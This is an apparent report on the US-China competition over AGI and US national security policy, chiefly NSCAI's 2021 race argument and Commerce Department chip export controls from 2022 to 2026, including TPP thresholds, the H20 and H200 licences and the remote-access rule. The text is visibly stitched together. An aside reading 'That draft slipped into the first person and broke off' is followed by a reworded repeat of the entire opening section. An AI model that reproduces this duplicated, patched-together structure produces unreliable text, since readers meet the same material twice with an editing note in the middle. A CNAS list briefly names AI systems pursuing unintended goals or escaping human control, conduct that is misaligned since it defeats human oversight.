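# The US-China competition over AGI and how it shapes US national security policy on AI

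## The terms, the institutions and the argument from falling behind

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2022, American officials have cited the fear that China could overtake the United States as a reason for a growing number of policies. These include export controls on advanced chips, proposals for a state programme to build human-level AI, limits on Chinese technology and resistance to slowing AI development. Each policy rests on claims about China's aims and capabilities, and the evidence for those claims ranges from good to very limited.

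### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. People in Washington do not always distinguish between the two. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses AGI to mean human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, described something close to superintelligence. Its AGI, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported, would equal or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". US government texts since September 2026 also use the term "Super Intelligence", often more loosely than researchers do.

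The goal of reaching AGI first is also vaguer than it sounds, because people disagree about what would count as reaching it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes each contributor's own definition of AGI. Its editors noticed that most of these definitions describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range, with a degree of autonomy. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official, expects no clear moment of arrival and thinks one could argue that a form of AGI already exists. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise ties the dangers to growing abilities, such as stronger reasoning and greater autonomy, rather than to a single milestone.

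A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Compute is the processing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run such models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient of AI development. Anthropic is an interested party, because it competes with Chinese developers and favours keeping them behind. NSCAI, a US government commission, had ranked talent first in *Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2021). The ranking matters because American companies develop the most capable chips and Washington can withhold them.

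An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through the company that runs it. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe, though he adds that many "open" developers don't release their training data. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

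Embodied AI is AI built into robots, vehicles, drones or other systems that sense and act in the physical world. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device, placed inside or outside the skull, that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer.

### Who can do what in Washington

Congress writes the laws and controls the money. It sets security policy on AI mainly through the annual defence act, which passes nearly every year and so attracts provisions that might not pass alone. Committees also hold hearings, where company executives and China specialists put claims on the record. The USCC is a bipartisan body that advises Congress but cannot make policy, so its best-known recommendation on AI, a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, was not binding.

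The Commerce Department has stronger powers. Its export rules require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or firms. Exporters also need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on its Entity List, and the department usually refuses to grant one. The first big package of chip controls, in October 2022, used both, as the list of measures in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* shows.

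Presidents act through executive orders, which direct the agencies, and action plans, which set priorities but cannot by themselves spend new money or change a statute. President Trump's AI Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits". *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, repeats this line with approval. The Pentagon buys and fields AI systems. The intelligence agencies also use AI, and they supply many of the judgements about China that everyone else relies on.

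### The race view in 2021

The fullest early statement of the race view came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). A 2018 defence bill created it, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, as Axios reported in *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). Their companies sell computing services and stood to gain from the federal spending that the commission later recommended. That is a reason to examine the commission's evidence closely, though it does not make the commission wrong.

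In its *Final Report* of March 2021, NSCAI wrote that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It added that advances in AI build on themselves and "confer significant first-mover advantages". In their covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications.

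Much of later US policy appears in the commission's recommendations. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. It asked Congress to double non-defence research funding for AI every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It wanted the Pentagon to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025, and the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting scientific and technical intelligence. It also proposed a new White House council under the vice president to coordinate the strategy.

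The commission was milder, though, than some who later took up its argument. It held that the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade, Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. It also saw the race as mainly over AI as a broad technology for industry, surveillance and war, rather than over AGI. A January 2021 NSCAI draft described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed".

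That had changed by January 2025. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, was by then describing an open contest for leadership in AGI itself, which it called "the next general purpose technology" (SCSP, 2025). The Wire China reported that the wish for an AGI lead had also helped motivate the Biden administration's chip controls.

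### Four premises

The argument from falling behind, in its AGI form, has four premises:

1. Whoever gets AGI first gains a large or lasting advantage.
2. China is trying to get it.
3. China is close enough to succeed.
4. The proposed policy would improve the US position.

Each premise can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about 24%. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that 24% is enough to act on if the loss would be catastrophic. But the same reasoning applies to the harm a bad policy could do, so high stakes make it more important to defend the fourth premise.

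Start with the advantage of being first. CNAS sets out five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend or escape human control
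- downstream political effects

The list supports the race view less than it appears to. A loss of control could harm the winner first. The political effects could also weaken the country that has AGI, which is why CNAS recommends programmes to protect social cohesion at home.

CNAS also objects more generally that capability does not turn into power by itself. A state with AGI would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this could be unworkable. Edelman cites a precedent from telecommunications, where the United States rolled out 5G networks on a large scale but its security officials still relied on foreign-made hardware.

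Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the boldest case for a decisive lead. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, producing hacking that cripples an opponent's forces and impenetrable missile defences. He also thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the military claims. He argues that a disarming first strike or a perfect defence would have to work the first time, without realistic testing, against an opponent that can add decoys, randomise its movements, take systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a weapon. He concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

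I find Fearon's argument the stronger one where it applies, but it applies only to nuclear deterrence, and a country can lose a great deal of influence without anyone invading it.

That draft slipped into the first person and broke off. The complete section below replaces it.

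## The terms, the institutions and the argument from falling behind

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2022 American officials have justified a growing number of policies partly by the fear that China could pull ahead. These include export controls on advanced chips, proposals for a state programme to build human-level AI, limits on Chinese technology and resistance to slowing AI development. Each policy rests on claims about what China wants and can do, and the evidence for those claims ranges from good to very weak.

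### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. People in Washington do not always distinguish between the two. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses AGI to mean human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, used a much more demanding definition. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that AGI, as the commission defined it, would equal or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Since September 2026, US government texts have also used the term "Super Intelligence", often with a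 looser meaning.

Analysts also disagree about what would count as reaching AGI, which makes "getting there first" a vague idea. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes each contributor's own definition, and most of these describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range, with a degree of autonomy. R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official, expects no clear moment of arrival and thinks one could argue that a form of AGI already exists (Brookings, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise ties the dangers to growing abilities, such as stronger reasoning and greater autonomy, rather than to a single milestone.

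A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Compute is the processing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run such models. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient of AI development. Anthropic has an interest in this question because it competes with Chinese developers. Five years earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US government commission, had ranked talent first in its chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. This ranking matters for US policy because American companies develop the most capable chips and Washington can withhold them.

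An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model can use it only through a service that its developer controls. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe, though a developer can publish the parameters and still keep the training data private. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

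Embodied AI is AI built into robots, vehicles, drones or other systems that sense and act in the physical world. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device, inside or outside the skull, that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer.

### Who can do what in Washington

Congress writes the laws and controls the money. It makes security policy on AI mainly through the annual defence act, which passes reliably, so members attach provisions that might not pass alone. Committees also hold hearings, where company executives and China specialists put claims on the record. The USCC is a bipartisan adviser with no power to make policy, so its best-known recommendation on AI, a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, was not binding.

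The Commerce Department has stronger tools. Its export rules require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or firms. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and the department usually refuses to grant one. The first big package of chip controls, in October 2022, used both, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* shows.

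Presidents act through executive orders, which direct the agencies, and through action plans, which set priorities but cannot by themselves change a statute. President Trump's AI Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits". *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, repeats this line with approval. The Pentagon buys and fields AI systems. The intelligence agencies also use AI, and they supply judgements about China that the rest of the government relies on.

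### The race view in 2021

The NSCAI gave the fullest early statement of the race view. A 2018 defence bill created the commission, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, as Axios reported in *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). These three companies sell computing services and stood to gain from the federal spending that the commission later recommended. This is a reason to look closely at the commission's evidence, though it does not make the commission wrong.

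NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, said that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade if trends did not change, and that advances in AI build on themselves and "confer significant first-mover advantages". Schmidt and Work's covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications.

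Much of later US policy appears in the commission's recommendations. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. It asked the government to double non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It wanted the Pentagon to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025, and the intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting scientific and technical intelligence. It also proposed a new White House council under the vice president to coordinate the strategy.

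In two respects, though, NSCAI was milder than some who later took up its argument. It held that the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade, as Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. It also saw the race as being over AI as a broad technology for industry, surveillance and war, and AGI was not its main worry. In a January 2021 draft, it described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed".

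By January 2025, the competition had shifted to AGI itself. In a memo that month, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Schmidt founded after the commission closed, described the two countries as openly competing for leadership in AGI (SCSP, 2025). The Wire China reported that the wish to secure an AGI lead had also helped motivate the Biden administration's chip controls.

### Four premises

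The argument from falling behind, in its AGI form, has four premises:

1. Whoever gets AGI first gains a large or lasting advantage.
2. China is trying to get it.
3. China is close enough to succeed.
4. The proposed policy would improve the US position.

Each of the four premises needs its own evidence. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about 24%. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that 24% is enough to justify acting if the loss would be catastrophic. But a bad policy can also do great harm when the stakes are high, so the defender still has to show that the policy would help.

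On the advantage of being first, CNAS sets out five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend or escape human control
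- downstream political effects

The list gives the race view less support than it appears to, because a loss of control could harm the winner first. AGI's political effects could also weaken the country that has it, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the social shock at home and abroad.

CNAS also objects more generally that capability does not turn into power by itself. A state with AGI would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Edelman cites 5G as a precedent. The United States rolled out the networks on a large scale, but its security officials still relied on foreign hardware.

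Situational Awareness, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, makes the boldest case on the other side. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, with hacking that cripples much of an opponent's forces and missile defences that nothing can penetrate. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes this. He argues that a disarming first strike or a perfect defence would have to work without any real-world test, against an opponent who can add decoys, randomise its movements, take systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a weapon. So even a state with an enormous economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But Fearon's argument covers only nuclear deterrence, and a country can lose a great deal of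 influence without being invaded.

Whether an economic lead would last is a separate question. The RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two competing economies and tracked the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which teaches developers how to improve the AI and brings in profits that pay for more hardware. The lead grows only if this feedback outpaces rivals' imitation and investment. To use invented numbers, if reinvestment widens a 10-point lead by 20% a year while imitation removes 30%, about 3.5 points remain after ten years. If the two rates are swapped, the lead grows to about 26 points.

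Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found both convergence and runaway dominance across a wide range of assumptions. Dominance did not require AI that rapidly improves itself. But the model assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, and it leaves out misalignment. It identifies the conditions under which a lead would last but does not estimate how likely they are. No country has yet turned an AGI lead into lasting dominance, so there is no direct evidence on whether a lead would last. Leaders may act on the possibility anyway. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, warns that the mere belief that a rival is close to a decisive weapon could prompt a preventive attack.

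The claim that China is trying to develop AGI often rests on evidence of broader ambitions in AI. A Chinese plan to lead the world in AI is not a plan to build AGI, and CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Edelman says that estimates of the US lead range from three to 18 months. US officials have expressed both confidence and alarm. In clips that Brookings played, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race.

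Even if the first three premises are true, they do not establish which policy to adopt. AI companies have used the race with China to argue for building new energy infrastructure, scrapping state regulation and allowing access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China. Each of those measures needs its own argument. A policy can also backfire. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that racing rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety, so the United States might reach AGI first by moving faster but end up worse off. Sarah Kreps herself takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the long, ambiguous run-up to AGI is the dangerous part, and that a quicker and more transparent race could be more stable.

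### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence recur in the debate, and people regularly ask more of them than they can give.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | What a government says it wants, and by when | Whether the money follows and the plan succeeds |
| Statements by executives | What a company says it is building | Whether it can; executives also speak to investors and regulators |
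| Publication counts | How much research a country does, and in which fields | Whether the research leads to working systems |
| Benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) | How models compare on those tasks at that date | Cost, real-world use, and models that nobody has released |
| Chip counts | How much training and use a country could support | How efficiently engineers use the chips, and for what |
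| Intelligence | Secret programmes and private intentions | Whether the judgement is sound, since outsiders cannot check the sources |

Counts of papers or chips can mislead as measures of the race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. The institute's tracker counts highly cited research papers, so the figure is good evidence of research strength but not of who has the better products. Chip counts can understate China's position because, as Brookings describes, Chinese laboratories have concentrated on getting more performance out of limited compute. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what a model can do, but participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion saw a persistent gap between the usual measures of progress and the abilities that matter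 for national security.

The NSCAI's January 2021 draft used several kinds of evidence. For China's intentions, it cited the 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and is the right kind of source for that purpose. For the claim that China was already a peer in some areas, it cited an essay by Schmidt, the commission's own chair, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison. For the claim that China could overtake the United States within a decade, it cited the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the news outlet Tortoise Media. Such a ranking combines many indicators into one score, and its value as a forecast depends on how its compilers chose and weighted them.

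## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

The chip controls are the oldest and most developed of the American policies based on the argument that the United States must not fall behind China. American companies design the best AI chips, and the United States and its allies control the machines that make them. In theory, without those chips, Chinese developers can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, so the American lead lasts longer.

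The claim about who controls supply has the best support. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that publishes on AI risk and wants tighter controls. The link between compute and a lead in AI is weaker, because good engineers get more out of each chip. Chips are also small, valuable and easy to use remotely, so a ban on selling them to Chinese companies does not by itself stop those companies from using them.

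Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known official statement of the theory in a speech in September 2022. He said the United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government that wants only a fixed lead can let older chips go to China as newer ones appear, but one that wants the largest possible lead has to keep holding them back. Much of the later argument over Nvidia's chips is about which of these aims to pursue.

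The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export rules, issued its first big package three weeks later, on 7 October 2022. The published reasons were military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's spending on defence modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) spelled out the role of AI, stating that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted such models in order to surpass the militaries of the United States and its allies.

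Officials also had AGI partly in mind, according to The Wire China's reporting mentioned above, but this is harder to establish. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, has since argued that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. His argument implies that he takes superintelligence seriously, but he made it after leaving office, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters expected in 2022. The controls did not need an AGI motive, because the use of supercomputers to help design missiles is a reason to restrict chips even if AGI never arrives.

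### How the rule measures a chip

BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Bit length is the size of those numbers. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers already count them that way in their data sheets, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it first.

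Nvidia lists the H100, its leading AI chip of 2022, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the speed by the bit length gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product hardly changes. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and the chip can skip them. The rule doesn't count this shortcut, so the lower figure applies.

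The main threshold is 4,800. The table applies the formula to five chips, using the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | TPP as a multiple of 4,800 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
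| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit the export controls that BIS tightened in October 2023. BIS had added a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to cover small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip below the main threshold still needs some form of clearance if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It is 32 below the TPP threshold in the first combination and 0.3 below the density threshold in the second.

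TPP also doesn't measure memory bandwidth. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over, so bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has more bandwidth than the H100, so although it is a poor chip for training a frontier model, it is quite a good one for running an existing model.

### From tightening to selling

The 2022 rule originally restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling otherwise similar chips, the A800 and H800, to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and required licences for many more countries. It also applied a presumption of denial to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, meaning that officials refuse licences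 for sales to them unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve.

Chipmakers complained that BIS gave them too little warning. The bureau answered that if it had delayed the 2022 rule by six months, Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment and parts. Any control of this kind faces the same problem, which helps explain why BIS so often issues rules suddenly and then has to fix them.

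The Biden administration added more rules late in its term. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Since that month, US rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package chips for other companies.

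The AI diffusion rule, also issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious step. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it to try to regulate the spread of large chip clusters worldwide and, for the first time, to control the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), which took eighteen months.

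In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. This stopped the trade, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of about $5.5 billion. In July officials said they would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

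On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would receive 25%, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary for clients. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, which the administration had blocked from sale to China eight months earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The table shows where these numbers come from: they sit just above AMD's MI325X and well below Blackwell. An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

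- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale.
- Shipments of a product to China must not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and stop unauthorised remote access.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave the country.

This brought back something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. China could buy the H200 because Nvidia's American customers already had better chips.

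Officials then approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Under the 50% cap, Nvidia and AMD would have to ship at least 1.76 million of the same products to American customers before all 880,000 could go to China.

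None of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China had shipped by May, so the licences had added nothing to Chinese compute. 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips in order to protect China's own chip industry. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, as its chief financial officer confirmed on an earnings call. The licences are still good evidence of what Washington was prepared to allow.

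### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them in other countries. 80,000 Hours calls this China's biggest channel for American compute. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model.

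For years, it was unclear whether the law restricted chip exports to companies outside China that sold computing time to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought chips for this purpose. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then climbed the list of the biggest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

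A second loophole allowed physical shipments of chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. It opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, and nobody has said how many chips went through it, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. On the last weekend of May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce licensing for those branches too, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), which cited Reuters. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it did not restrict renting.

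The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally addressed the renting of chips through remote access with an interim rule, which it announced on 15 November 2026 and filed for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but the rule covers the same class of hardware that earlier rules called advanced computing chips, and its thresholds don't depend on superintelligence.

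Under the new control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations defines aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) took from TechCrunch. If the 300 servers in Malaysia had each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, their aggregate TPP would have been about 38 million, about three times the limit.

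Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres that share work. The rule still applies after the chips are sold, so a data centre that begins with local customers needs permission if it later rents above the threshold to a Chinese company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators who already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. This could matter to ByteDance, which both ranks videos and trains models.

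The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. BIS also formally repealed the diffusion rule, which it had never enforced.

The legal basis for restricting these rentals is open to challenge. BIS now holds that the 2023 rule barred them all along. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the power to regulate that service. Its support for the bill suggests that it believed it lacked this power. BIS's announcement also states that the Treasury and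 the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, became the test case for enforcement after allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of New York Times reporting, Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, an administrative decision that does not prove they committed a crime.

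### The 2027 defence bill

Congress had been working towards its own controls for most of the year. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In July, members tried to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

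The Nvidia controversy strengthened these efforts. It made the existing licences politically harder to defend, and House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the bill.

By 4 December the measures had cleared their main obstacle. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes the three bills as follows:

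- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent overseas.
- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly.

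The details of both bills were still changing. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, described the Overwatch ban as permanent, while Eastland's later report gives the 18-month minimum. As first introduced, the Overwatch bill would instead have given Congress 30 days to block individual licences. An earlier version of the Match Act would have forbidden companies to service restricted machines in China, but the current, milder version would allow it with American permission.

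Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the Overwatch Act would mostly turn his stated policy into law and take away his freedom to change it. According to Eastland, the ban starts at Blackwell, so it would not cover the older H200.

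### Denying or selling

The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China is stronger than its critics often allow. Chinese developers who build their software around these chips find it hard to switch. Each chip they buy from Nvidia is also one they don't buy from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, so Huawei earns less to spend on better chips and gets less practice with demanding customers. Blocking sales gives Huawei a protected market. Soon after the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on to BIS a similar warning from a constituent, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Huang makes the same argument today, and Nvidia would profit if Washington accepted it.

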